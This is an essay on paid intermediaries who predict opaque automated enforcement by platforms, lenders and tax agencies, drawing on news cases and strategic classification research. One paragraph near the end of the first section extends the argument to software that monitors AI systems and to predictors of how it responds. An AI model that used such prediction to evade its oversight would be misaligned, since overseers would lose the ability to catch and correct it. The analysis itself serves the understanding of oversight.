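# Intermediaries that predict automated enforcement and sell the advice

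## What these intermediaries sell and why a market for them exists

Many organisations now judge people by automated rules. Tax offices use software to choose which returns to audit, search engines use it to rank web pages, lenders refuse loans based on credit scores, and advertising platforms suspend accounts before any employee has looked at them. These organisations keep the details of their rules partly secret, and each rule has attracted intermediaries, third parties who take money to predict the rule, advise on it or supply what a client needs to pass it. They include tax accountants, search engine optimisers, credit repair firms, agencies that rent out advertising accounts, sellers of fake reviews and services that test malware against virus scanners. Their work ranges from ordinary professional help to crime.

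Rochelle Marinato, who runs a Pilates business on Australia's Gold Coast, became a customer of this trade in 2025. On 28 June she posted a video of three of her dogs at an open window to her own Instagram account. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, emailed her that she had breached its standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and suspended both her account and her company's. According to *Woman loses £25,000 after posting video of her dogs to Instagram* (Vij, 2025), she contacted Meta 22 times, lost an appeal that Meta had left to its AI, and had a lawyer write to Meta's offices, which did not reply. She estimated her lost sales at 50,000 Australian dollars. The notice, quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Bans Instagram User for Posting Video of her Dogs* (2025), warned that "All your information will be permanently deleted." So she went to a third party and, according to a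 later LADbible article, paid it. She told an interviewer that "It worked" but did not explain how.

Meta is the enforcer here, meaning the body that applies an automated rule to people and acts on the result. The rule is the procedure the enforcer uses to decide whom to block, audit, rank or refuse, and it is often a score with a cut-off. For example, Amazon gives the outside merchants on its marketplace an Account Health rating between 0 and 1,000 that shows them whether they risk deactivation, according to a staff post by Danika_Amazon in *Writing an Amazon Account Health appeal*.

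In a case like Marinato's, Meta wants to know whether someone is exploiting children, but software cannot observe that directly. It has to measure a proxy, such as a visual pattern that often goes with the forbidden material. The signal is the information that proxies give the enforcer about what it wants to know. A signal degrades when honest and dishonest cases come to look more alike, and sharpens when they come to look more different. Marinato's case was a false positive, an honest case that the rule treated as a violation. She also faced an opaque rule, one whose workings the enforcer does not publish. Meta publishes its standards but not the method its software uses to find breaches.

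It can be unclear whether a case is a false positive. In the Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), the pseudonymous owner of a pet-sticker shop describes setting up a Meta advertising account with an AI-assisted browser tool that fills in web forms. Meta restricted the business for "automation-related activity". It had correctly detected automation, since software had filled in the forms. The shop was a false positive if Meta's concern is fraud by automated accounts, but not if its concern is automation itself. The owner took 155 days to get the account back.

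### Why people pay

The first reason for this market is that losing an account can mean losing income. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules in March 2026, then rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not appeal again. The *Financial Times*, excerpted by beSpacific in *Amazon crackdown on sellers spawns new legal industry*, found that Amazon had also stopped millions of accounts from selling and that even a temporary suspension could be a critical blow to a small firm.

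At these stakes, a service can be worth buying even if it helps only a little. Someone who stands to lose an amount L and pays a fee f for help comes out ahead on average if the help raises the chance of saving L by more than f/L. With $50,000 at stake and a fee of $2,500, that threshold is five percentage points. A client with a single case can't tell a service that raises the chance by five points from one that does nothing, so frauds can easily make money in this market too.

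Secrecy is the second reason. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, took its first case about a permanent account ban. It agreed with the ban because the account holder had threatened a journalist with violence. But in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board also found Meta's rules on disabling accounts unclear and noted that the restrictions Meta places on Instagram accounts before disabling them are not public. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. The commenters were self-selected, so their comments cannot show how often Meta errs, but they do show that many people want an explanation. In Germany, the regulator for online platforms received over 2,000 complaints in 2025, and according to Notebookcheck the most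 common was that platforms restricted accounts or content without properly explaining why. Some of this secrecy is a defence. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) lists reduced transparency among the ways designers can respond when people have learned to exploit their rules.

Meta denies that its software does worse than people. Constantin quotes a spokesman who said that, compared with human moderators, Meta's latest software finds 10% more violations and gets 13% fewer decisions wrong, and that older tools had banned the accounts in the news coverage. Both figures are relative to human staff, so without knowing how many mistakes the staff made, nobody can work out how many honest users lose their accounts. On platforms with 3.56 billion users, even a very low rate of mistaken bans leaves intermediaries with plenty of potential clients.

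Appeals can also fail after the account holder reaches a support agent. The sticker-shop owner spent four days in chats and three hours on hold to reach one, who said that the violation was "system detected" and that she could not open the case herself. The agent escalated it, and nine days later the appeal failed. Support staff could see the Facebook page of MyTU, a Lithuanian bank, but could not unblock it, and six months later it was still locked, according to the BBC's *Firms say Meta not helping them to recover hacked accounts*. Some of the Oversight Board's commenters had opened new accounts to subscribe to Meta Verified, which includes round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help.

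In several of these stories, knowing someone did work. Athenia Rodney, whose community group lost its accounts after hackers seized them, sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn. Constantin reports that nothing helped until *The New York Times* stepped in. The threatened journalist in the Oversight Board's case had the opposite problem, because the abusive account stayed up. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. A contact inside the company is plainly valuable to both kinds of victim, and people without one may try to buy one.

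The last reason is that a specialist sees far more cases than a client does. Marinato saw one decision about one video, while the four law firms in the *Financial Times* report each handled hundreds or thousands of cases, mostly brought by Amazon sellers. Newser, summarising a 2018 article in *The Verge*, describes Cynthia Stine, a Texas consultant with 25 employees who charged $2,500 and took on about 100 appeals a month. Amazon had suspended one of her clients, who sold genuine Nike shoes, and told him only that the shoes were "not as described". Stine's team worked out that a few buyers had complained that the shoes ran small. A seller who had never seen another suspension would have had little reason to guess that. Much of such a fee pays for pooling, the practice of combining many clients' experiences to infer a rule.

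### Four things for sale

Prediction services estimate whether a rule will flag the customer. The main example in Sax and Wang's *From threat to opportunity* (2025) is credit scoring. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, sells reports at $19.95 for data from one credit bureau or $59.85 for all three. Buyers learn how much each component counts (35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed) and can use a simulator with 24 scenarios to see what, say, a new mortgage application might do to their score. Sax and Wang see a bad incentive when a company sells insight into its own formula, because it can charge for that insight only while the formula stays obscure, and so gains by keeping it that way. The incentive is weaker for outside sellers, who also profit from the secrecy but usually have no power to prolong it.

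Advice is guidance on what to change. Stine's appeals are one example. Another was Tinder Concierge, a service the dating app announced in 2020 and then dropped, which offered help from its own staff in writing a profile for between $20 and $50 a month. Sax and Wang explain that advice nearly always concerns the client's inputs because a user can change a photograph or a habit, but can't directly control the formula that turns those into a score, and has even less control over what the company chooses to predict.

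Some clients would rather buy what the rule checks for than learn how to produce it, so intermediaries supply accounts, links and documents. Wright (2026) reports in *An open market for buying and selling social media accounts* that an Instagram account with more than 390,000 followers sold for $6,000 in March 2026. The buyer of such an account gets an audience and a history that someone else built.

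Protected access lets a customer avoid a rule or face weaker enforcement of it. Companies sell mild forms of it themselves. The Hustle's *Would you pay to get your Instagram account back?* mentions that Meta Verified subscribers get priority in the queue for customer service. Outsiders sell stronger forms. BuzzFeed News's *Creators Are Turning To Shady Instagram Dealers To Restore Their Suspended Accounts* describes dealers who claimed to work for Facebook or to know someone there, and who charged hundreds or thousands of dollars to restore an account. The price went up if Instagram deleted the account again. Some dealers appeared to be scammers, but according to people in the influencer business, others seemed to have access that let them restore an account immediately.

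Not everyone who loses an account pays an intermediary. Instagram locked out Jazmyn Gillies, a Sydney events organiser, days after she launched her business, according to Michael West Media's *Why small business is fighting back against Meta bans*. She bought verification and considered paying outside services, but eventually gave up on the account.

### Correction and gaming

Any of the four services can help someone correct an enforcer's error or game the enforcer into making one. Correction means getting the enforcer to fix a real error about someone. Gaming means changing the proxies without changing the thing they stand for. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of an imaginary rule that estimates health from food purchases and a fitness tracker. Someone who responds by exercising and eating well changes both the estimate and their health, so they are not gaming the rule. Someone who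 buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the tracker to the dog is gaming it, because only the estimate changes.

Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" without blame, and their cases include people with nothing to hide, such as the sober driver who takes back roads on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints. Van den Boom goes further in *The right to game AI-systems* and defends gaming in insurance, health and welfare as a legitimate way to contest a decision. Van den Boom calls the proposal speculative, but it is somewhat persuasive where appeals are ineffective. Its weakness is that the enforcer sees only the altered proxy and can't tell whether an honest person or a fraudster altered it, so even well-meant gaming can harm the next honest person.

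Seeking a correction is hard to distinguish from gaming the system in appeals. Amazon had emailed another of Stine's clients, a seller named Plansky, accusing him of manipulating reviews. According to Newser, someone had framed him. Stine's first rule was that a seller must confess, because Amazon dislikes finger-pointing. Plansky therefore looked for something true to admit and chose the discounts he had given in return for reviews before Amazon banned the practice. Amazon rejected the appeal. Plansky wanted a correction, but his method looks a lot like gaming, because Amazon apparently treated contrition as a sign of good future conduct and an innocent seller could only imitate it.

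One firm can easily come to sell both, because what it knows about a rule is as useful to guilty clients as to innocent ones. The seller of real Nikes was saved by explaining that buyers had merely found the shoes small, and a counterfeiter could give the same explanation in an appeal. The firm often cannot check which kind of client it has, and both kinds pay the same fee and bring the same uninformative notice.

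On Amazon's marketplace, for example, Ephraim Rosenberg made a living as a consultant to sellers. He also paid an Amazon employee in Seattle more than $18,000 for confidential information, and received two years' probation, including a year of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention*. Prosecutors had charged him along with five others, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, put the bribes at over $100,000 and the resulting unfair advantage at more than $100 million. The business continued after the arrests. EcommerceBytes discusses a Bloomberg investigation into middlemen who sell access to Amazon insiders, both to merchants who want to boost their sales and to merchants who want a suspended account back. One merchant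 said that a go-between had offered to bribe an employee either to reinstate him or to release $90,000 that Amazon had frozen. He also said that Amazon had never let him submit his evidence. If he was right, the go-between was selling bribery to a merchant who may have had legitimate grounds for a correction.

The other, cruder example is an operator known as OBN, whom ProPublica investigated. He abused Meta's own systems to get Instagram accounts wrongly banned, and Meta acknowledged that he had some short-term success. Kay Jenkins, a Miami estate agent with about 100,000 followers, says that he had her account banned and then duped her into paying him to get it back.

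### What to ask of each trade

A trade like this can leave an enforcer with better or worse evidence, depending on how information moves. Determining the effect in each case requires asking what the intermediary learned about the enforcer, what the enforcer learned from the intermediary's activity, and who paid.

In the Nike case, Stine learned that complaints about fit can lead to a suspension. Amazon could have learned from the appeal, if anybody there took note of it, that its "not as described" category grouped complaints about tight shoes with complaints about fake ones. The seller bore the cost, though the mistake was not his. In the bribery case, the consultants got their knowledge directly from Amazon's staff, and Amazon learned little until investigators exposed the scheme. The clients paid the bribes, but honest competitors presumably lost more, in sales that went to people with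 inside information.

Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better able to game automated systems, because gaming takes information, time and money. Paying a consultant to correct errors favors the same people. When clients like Marinato pay for corrections, the enforcer also bears little of the cost of its false positives and so has less reason to study them.

Automated oversight of AI raises the same question. AI companies now use software to monitor their systems, and anyone with a reason to evade that software can pay someone to predict how it will respond. Whoever runs the oversight needs to know what the predictor has learned, what its activity reveals, and who is paying it.

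## When advice blurs a signal and when it sharpens it

Computer scientists call the study of the contest between an enforcer and the people it judges strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the source of the standard model, begins with school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict how well an applicant will do. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

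In the model the enforcer moves first and commits to a rule f. The rule takes a person's features x, meaning everything the enforcer measures about them, and returns +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The person sees the rule and may then change their features from x to some other set z, at a cost c(x, z). They choose the z that maximises

f(z) − c(x, z).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 units on this scale. Someone the rule would reject therefore changes their features if an acceptable z costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. People the rule already accepts change nothing. The enforcer succeeds when its decision about z matches the correct decision about x, the person's features before any gaming.

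An enforcer that knows how hard it is for people to raise their scores can allow for that when it sets the rule. Suppose honest people score 50 or more out of 100, everyone else scores less, and anyone can add up to 10 points. A cut-off of 50 would let in everyone who starts at 40 or more. A cut-off of 60 would let in only honest people, though those who start between 50 and 60 would have to spend money or effort to reach it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, note that other researchers use the term "social burden" for the least effort a qualified person needs to pass.

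Hardt and colleagues tried this approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how hard or damaging it would be for a spammer to change each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of sending it. Their method beat a standard classifier even when these estimates were poor and the spammers gamed only a little. The method is efficient under some assumptions about the difficulty of changes but not others. In the general case, they proved that even getting close to the best possible rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP.

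An intermediary changes two things in this model: the cost c and the client's knowledge of f. In the example, suppose a lower cost lets an adviser's clients add 20 points while everyone else can still add only 10. No single cut-off then works for both groups. At 60, clients with true scores between 40 and 50 get in. Raising the cut-off to 70 keeps them out, but it also shuts out honest people between 50 and 60 who bought no advice. At 65, clients between 45 and 50 still get in, and honest people between 50 and 55 who bought no advice do not.

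### Uneven ability to game

The trouble there comes from the difference between clients and everyone else. If everyone had bought the same 20 points, a cut-off of 70 would have worked perfectly. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a general version of the problem. Each person in their model has a natural action η, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability γ. The enforcer sees only one number, x, and bases its treatment of people on x with a weight β. People respond by raising x to

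x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy x is for anyone to manipulate. For a search engine, η is a page's real relevance to a query and γ is how cheaply or eagerly its owner can optimise the page. Gaming ability covers more than skill. Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, also put under it a person's private gain from better treatment and their willingness to cheat.

The enforcer wants to know η, but a high x can come from a high η or a high γ. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) found that as the stakes rise, x reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural action. They also found that showing x to more observers can make it less informative to those who already used it. For instance, a credit score could become less informative to lenders once landlords and employers start using it, because more people would have reason to try to raise it.

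Frankel and Kartik's main result is that an enforcer should put less weight on x than its own data seem to justify. A simple case shows why. Let η and γ be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let m be 1. The enforcer's average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from ignoring part of what x reveals, and the second is the error from the gaming that the weight provokes. An enforcer that keeps re-estimating β from fresh data settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing to 0.59 would reduce the error to 0.29. That takes discipline, because at 0.59 an estimate from fresh data will always be about 0.74. Competition makes it harder still, since a bank that underuses credit information is at a disadvantage to its rivals.

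If a new advice trade doubles the spread (standard deviation) of gaming ability, the second term becomes 4β⁴ and the enforcer's lowest possible error rises from 0.29 to 0.46. The signal is still worth having, since ignoring x would give an error of 1, but the trade has reduced its value considerably.

A signal can stay informative even when people game it. If raising x is always easier for people with a higher η, they will raise it further than others do, and the enforcer can work out η exactly. Advice that mainly makes this easier for honest people can therefore sharpen a signal. *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* (Berman and Katona, 2013) models a market in which optimisation can improve a search engine's results. Other advice changes the thing the enforcer cares about, so following it is not gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey by Podimata (2025),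 gives the example of paying off old debts, which makes a borrower more creditworthy as well as raising the score.

### A worked example

Advice to dishonest people can also help the enforcer. If a rule blocks 5% of 700 honest accounts and 80% of 300 fraudulent ones, it passes 665 honest accounts and 60 fraudulent ones, so 8.3% of the accounts that pass are fraudulent.

An adviser then signs up half the fraudsters and cuts their chance of being blocked from 80% to 20%. Of its 150 clients, 120 now pass, along with 30 of the fraudsters who have no adviser. The share of passing accounts that are fraudulent rises to 18.4%.

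But buying from the same supplier may leave the clients with a shared trace, such as the same payment details or the same phrases in their documents. Suppose the enforcer finds a trace that 90% of the adviser's clients carry but only 1% of honest accounts do, and that honest accounts are equally likely to carry it whether or not they pass the original rule. If the enforcer blocks every account with the trace, it stops 108 of the 120 clients who had got through and loses about seven more honest accounts. The fraudulent share falls to 6.0%.

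| Stage | Honest accounts that pass | Fraudulent accounts that pass | Fraudulent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 665 | 60 | 8.3% |
| Adviser helps half the fraudsters | 665 | 150 | 18.4% |
| Enforcer also blocks the trace | 658 | 42 | 6.0% |

The enforcer is now better off than before the adviser started. The original rule had to judge fraudsters one at a time, but half of them are now the adviser's clients, and most of those clients carry the trace. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the trace lets the enforcer observe gaming ability directly instead of guessing it from x. The enforcer breaks even when about 75% of clients carry the trace, and below that the adviser makes the signal worse overall. Because the trace hurts the adviser's business, an adviser who discovers it has a strong reason to remove it.

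The example also assumes that honest people rarely use the adviser, but they often do. Rochelle Marinato, the Pilates instructor who paid a third party to recover her Instagram account, had done nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of the honest accounts are also clients, with the same 90% chance of carrying the trace, and that the adviser does not lower their original 5% risk. If the enforcer blocks accounts that carry the trace, it blocks about 101 honest accounts instead of 35. The fraudulent share of accounts that pass barely changes, at 6.6%, so an enforcer that tracked only that figure would think its new rule was working well.

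### Responding to a rule nobody can see

The adviser's other product is knowledge of f. One might expect an enforcer to gain whenever people lack it, but Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed that it can lose. Their enforcer is a firm such as a bank, which designs its rule in Hardt and colleagues' way, on the assumption that applicants know f, and then keeps f secret. The applicants form an estimate, f̂, from decisions they have seen, and respond to that instead. The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when people respond to f̂ minus its error rate when they respond to f:

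price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

When the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

A small error in f̂ can do a lot of damage, because people change their features only as much as they think they need to. In the earlier example, the cut-off is 60 and honest people can reach it from 50. If applicants believe the cut-off is 59, every honest person below that raises their score to 59 and stops, and the bank rejects them all. If applicants believe it is 61, most honest people overshoot and pass, and only those between 50 and 51 give up, because they can't reach 61. Ghalme and colleagues proved that when secrecy changes someone's outcome in this way, it always hurts them, since they would have passed under a published rule.

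In their simulation with artificial data, the price was about 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few decisions. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 decisions, by which time f̂ was almost identical to f. They also used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated applicants who could alter six features such as their use of bank cards. When these applicants had seen few decisions, the price was about 9 points, and about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed under the secret one. The price was still about 4 points when applicants had seen 4,096 decisions. Prosper's data include a social network, so the researchers also simulated applicants who learned from their friends. In one simulated case, a woman's unaltered application would have won her a loan, but nearly all the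 people she could observe had been turned down, so she changed her details to be safe and the lender rejected her.

These results apply to a bank that prepares for well-informed applicants and then keeps them uninformed. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the bank does better by keeping its rule secret, and they showed that secrecy stops being a problem if the bank can predict what applicants will believe. Their results still suggest that some advisers help enforcers. An adviser who has seen thousands of decisions brings clients' estimates closer to the real rule, and in the Prosper simulation more such information recovered about 5 of the 9 lost points. Honest people who can't pay for advice and have few contacts to ask are left with the bad estimates.

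Rules also change, and people then respond to old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an enforcer that judges people one after another and revises its rule as it goes. Each person knows only the earlier rules and responds to a weighted average of them, like a student who looks up last year's admission cut-off. In the worst case, an enforcer that hides its current rule can make many times more mistakes than one that reveals it. The multiple grows with the length of people's memories and with the number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same final one. If each older rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, this weighting alone can multiply the mistakes by roughly ten.

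The reason is that the enforcer can learn more from rejected applicants when people know the current rule. Those who cannot pass then leave their features unchanged, so the enforcer sees the original ones. When people are guessing, some change their features in vain, and the enforcer can't tell what the original ones were. Shao and colleagues' bounds cover worst-case sequences of people, enforcers that do not randomise and situations where a perfect rule exists, so the losses in practice may be much smaller. Still, the bounds suggest that an intermediary who sells out-of-date advice harms the enforcer as well as the client.

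### Pooling and randomised rules

Secrecy also weakens as clients share what they learn, and Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, measured how quickly. They used three datasets from earlier research in the field, covering credit-card fraud, credit risk and housing. The enforcer's rules were decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. People arrived one at a time, received a decision and reported it to a common pool, and each report had a 5% chance of being wrong. Everyone used the pool to update their beliefs about which tree the enforcer was using, and gamed the rules accordingly.

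On the card-fraud data, a fixed tree that the enforcer concealed was at first at least as accurate as any alternative. Within 100 pooled reports, it was no more accurate than if the enforcer had published it. Secrecy gave a larger initial advantage on the other two datasets, but that was also temporary. For comparison, Cynthia Stine's consultancy took on about 100 Amazon appeals a month. A real adviser would need more than 100 cases, because the people in the experiment already had a list of candidate trees and only had to identify the right one. The enforcer in the experiment also never replaced its tree, whereas a real enforcer could.

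Geary and Gouk propose instead that the enforcer publish two rules, announce that it will choose between them at random for each decision, and then do so. Pooling reports does not help clients against this, because a client who knows both rules perfectly still does not know which one they will face. On the card-fraud data, the mixture kept its accuracy however many reports came in. On the other two datasets, mixtures ended within 0.05 of a fully disclosed mixture's accuracy and were more accurate than the best single tree.

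Mixing discourages gaming in three ways. The first is dilution, which affects people who can satisfy either rule but not both. Gaming now gives them a half chance of acceptance instead of certain acceptance. The second is deterrence, which affects people for whom satisfying one rule would cost between 1 and 2 units. Certain acceptance is worth 2 units to them, but a half chance is worth only 1, so they leave their features alone. The third is settling, which affects people whom one of the two rules already accepts. They have a half chance without gaming, and they don't game the other rule if doing so costs more than the extra half chance is worth.

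Honest people can also lose out in each of these ways if at least one of the two rules rejects them as they are. The mixture therefore works best when both rules are accurate and the easiest way to game one does not help with the other. It improved accuracy over the best single tree by up to 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on credit risk and 0.15 on housing. Accuracy here weights honest and dishonest cases equally, so guessing would score 0.5. A third rule helped little on card fraud and sometimes made results worse on the other data.

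Those are the largest gains, and they appear only when the cost of gaming is moderate. When gaming is very expensive nobody does it, and when it is very cheap everyone satisfies both rules, so mixing the rules makes no difference in either case. Random rules also treat identical people differently. Geary and Gouk accept that this raises fairness questions, and Podimata adds that deploying such rules can be legally problematic. The enforcer must also really choose at random. Because outsiders cannot see whether it does, Geary and Gouk suggest that audits or publicly verifiable randomness may be necessary. Their model allows each person one attempt. If rejected applicants can reapply and face a fresh draw, someone with a 50% chance each time has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. An intermediary that controls many accounts is well placed to make those attempts.

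Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find by contrast that an enforcer can do better by revealing the result of the draw before people respond. Their enforcer has no data from before people began gaming its rules, so it must learn as it judges them, and they may arrive in the worst possible order. If people respond knowing only the probabilities, the enforcer's excess mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of people it judges. If it draws a rule and shows it to each person before they respond, the average excess per person shrinks towards zero. Geary and Gouk's enforcer did not face this problem because it trained on data from before anyone gamed its rules. An enforcer without such data has more reason to show people the rule it has drawn.

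### Advice on the law and advice on getting away with it

Lawyers sold predictions about enforcement long before anyone automated it, and economists have asked when this benefits society. Shavell's *Legal Advice* (1998) defines legal advice as information about legal rules, the probability and size of sanctions, and litigation. The economic analysis began with his *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (1988). According to Bundy and Elhauge's *Knowledge About Legal Sanctions* (1993), that article separates advice that tells people what sanctions to expect from advice that helps them lower those sanctions. If penalties are well set, people who learn what the law requires will avoid the harmful acts it punishes and go ahead with harmless ones they had wrongly thought illegal.

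Advice on the chance of detection has a weaker claim to social value. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) uses the standard economic model of accidents to compare how much legal advice people would buy with how much would be best for society. It considers advice about the liability a court ought to find and advice about the legal system's likely mistakes. People buy the right amount of advice about correct liability when the law makes them pay for any harm they cause, but too much when they must pay only if they were careless. They buy too much advice about the system's mistakes under either rule. A client who learns where inspectors never look avoids a penalty, but nobody else gains. Economists have also modelled how tax practitioners, who sell both kinds of advice, affect the tax agency's enforcement.

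After the event, lawyers in a lawsuit help choose what to show the tribunal. Kaplow and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Advice About Information to Present in Litigation*, observe that this can leave the tribunal with more information or less, and tends to help the client either way. Both effects appeared in the Amazon appeals. The Nike seller's appeal gave Amazon a fact it seems to have missed, while Plansky's confession to old discounts pointed Amazon away from what had really happened.

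In *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed* (1990), Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that such advice lowers the sanctions people expect and so may encourage bad conduct, but suggest that the law may be able to raise its penalties to compensate. In the worked example, the adviser cut its clients' risk of a block from 80% to 20%, so the enforcer would have to make the penalty four times as harsh to keep the expected penalty the same. The 5% of honest accounts that the rule blocks by mistake would then suffer the harsher penalty too. Bundy and Elhauge argue more generally that where innocent people also risk punishment, a higher penalty scares them away from useful activity.

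They also argue that both advice on what the law says and advice on sanctions can do good or harm. Any workable rule punishes some desirable conduct and misses some undesirable conduct, so accurate advice on the law can do harm by revealing loopholes. Advice on sanctions can do good if people had exaggerated the danger and given up something worthwhile. Whether it helps depends on which way people without advice tend to be wrong. It also depends on how people treat the law, since law-abiding people obey a prohibition whatever the odds of punishment, while others weigh the odds and would act on the advice.

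Opaque rules make the division even harder to apply. Anyone who could explain the Nike seller's suspension was giving both kinds of advice, on what Amazon objected to and how it noticed.

### Should enforcers keep their rules secret?

Bundy and Elhauge discuss the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's idea of "acoustic separation", in which the public hears a harsher rule than the one courts apply. For example, people hear that ignorance of the law is no excuse, although courts often accept it as one. The harsh rule encourages people to learn the law, while courts can still spare those who made an honest mistake. Legal advisers undo the separation by telling clients what courts do. A platform that publishes broad standards but enforces them selectively relies on a similar separation, and intermediaries who predict its enforcement undermine it in the same way.

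The basic reason for secrecy follows from Bambauer and Zarsky's account of gaming, since disclosure tells fraudsters as well as honest people which proxies to change. Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well, but they warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that, without selling anything, asked the public to donate data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

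Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, also legal scholars, argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that enforcers exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In their view, it causes harmful gaming only in the narrow range of cases where the proxy is loosely tied to what the enforcer cares about, people can easily alter it, and the alteration leads to a wrong decision. A lender could tell borrowers that it counts missed payments, since the obvious response is to pay on time, but a school that announced it was counting books would soon learn nothing from the count.

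That test seems right for proxies that are hard to fake. Secrecy does help with proxies that are easy to fake, but only until somebody works out the rule, and the pooling experiment suggests that a firm with a steady flow of clients could do so fairly quickly. After that, secrecy mostly keeps the rule from people who haven't paid to learn it, including honest people with a single case. Bundy and Elhauge worry about the same group when they consider bans on harmful legal advice. They expect that lawyers who feared punishment would hold back useful advice too, and that this would hurt poor and unsophisticated clients, and people with one small claim, the most.

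Podimata describes a compromise from Lee Cohen and colleagues in which the enforcer reveals just enough about its rule for qualified people to pass, but too little for unqualified people to game it. Geary and Gouk included a version of this partial disclosure in their pooling experiment, and on the card-fraud data it lost its advantage within the same 100 reports.

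## Tax accountants and algorithmic audits

In 1998 Italy began telling small businesses how much revenue its tax agency expected each of them to report. The scheme, Studi di Settore ("sector studies"), covered firms and self-employed people with annual sales of up to about 5.2 million euros. Most tax agencies keep such expectations secret. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores returns by computer and does not publish the formula, though Santoro and Fiorio (2011) note in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known* that many tax professionals claim to have recognised its main features.

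To set the Italian thresholds, the agency collected figures from businesses on their sales and on inputs such as staff, premises and purchases. It grouped similar businesses within each sector and estimated how much output a unit of each input normally yields in that group. The expected output of a business was the sum

B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + … + BₙXₙ,

where each X is the amount of an input that the business reported and each B is the agency's estimate of what a unit of that input yields. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency expected a certain kind of shop to sell 40,000 euros' worth of goods per employee and 300 euros' worth per square metre. A shop that reported two employees and 50 square metres would have a threshold of 95,000 euros.

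The agency also gave each return two marks, which Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020) describe in *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*. A return was "congruent" if the reported income was above the estimated minimum. It was "coherent" if each of the business's performance indicators fell within the range the agency expected for that type of business. The agency used both marks to help choose whom to audit.

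The system was vulnerable because taxpayers reported the inputs themselves. If the shop left one employee off its form, its threshold fell to 55,000 euros. The agency rarely audited reported inputs until at least 2006, according to Santoro and Fiorio. *Taxpaying Response of Small Firms to an Increased Probability of Audit* reports that the agency wrote to businesses in 2007 to discourage manipulation, warning that a thorough audit would become far more likely if the same "anomaly" appeared in the 2008 declaration.

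### Reporting just enough

Just before each tax season, the agency gave businesses and their accountants software that calculated the threshold from the information they were about to submit. Anyone who declared at least that amount was exempt by law from audits under the scheme, but could still face other kinds of audit.

Economists would expect businesses with higher true revenues to declare the threshold and hide the rest. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016 and found a large spike in declared revenues right above the threshold. The spike was larger where other measures, including VAT and property tax evasion and anonymous reports of tax cheating, suggested more evasion. Declared revenue had become a poor signal of true revenue for businesses in the spike, so the agency could not tell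 from the declaration whether a shop with a threshold of 95,000 euros had sold 95,000 or 150,000.

The marks still carried some information. Battaglini and colleagues found that, among audited returns, the share of income that taxpayers hid was about 11 percentage points lower for congruent returns than for similar returns without the mark, and about 10 points lower for coherent returns.

A disclosed threshold can also raise more money, even as it makes declarations less informative, because some businesses that would have declared less move up to it. Di Gregorio and colleagues tested this with Italy's reward regime, a reform introduced sector by sector from 2011. It gave businesses that met its requirements more protection from audits and promised closer attention to the rest. Businesses that had been declaring more than their threshold moved down towards it, and those that had been declaring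 less moved up. The increases outweighed the decreases, and over six years reported revenues rose by around 12% and reported gross profits by 16.2% in the sectors that the reform covered.

Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the disclosed threshold did better than a secret rule would have. The evidence is indirect, because the reform widened the difference in audit risk at a threshold everybody already knew, and no sector went back to secrecy. The conclusion also depends on their model, in which businesses weigh expected tax and penalties and are not risk-averse. The 16.2% reflects the threat of closer attention as well as the reward. Still, the study is good evidence that an enforcer can benefit from publishing a cut-off even when people game it.

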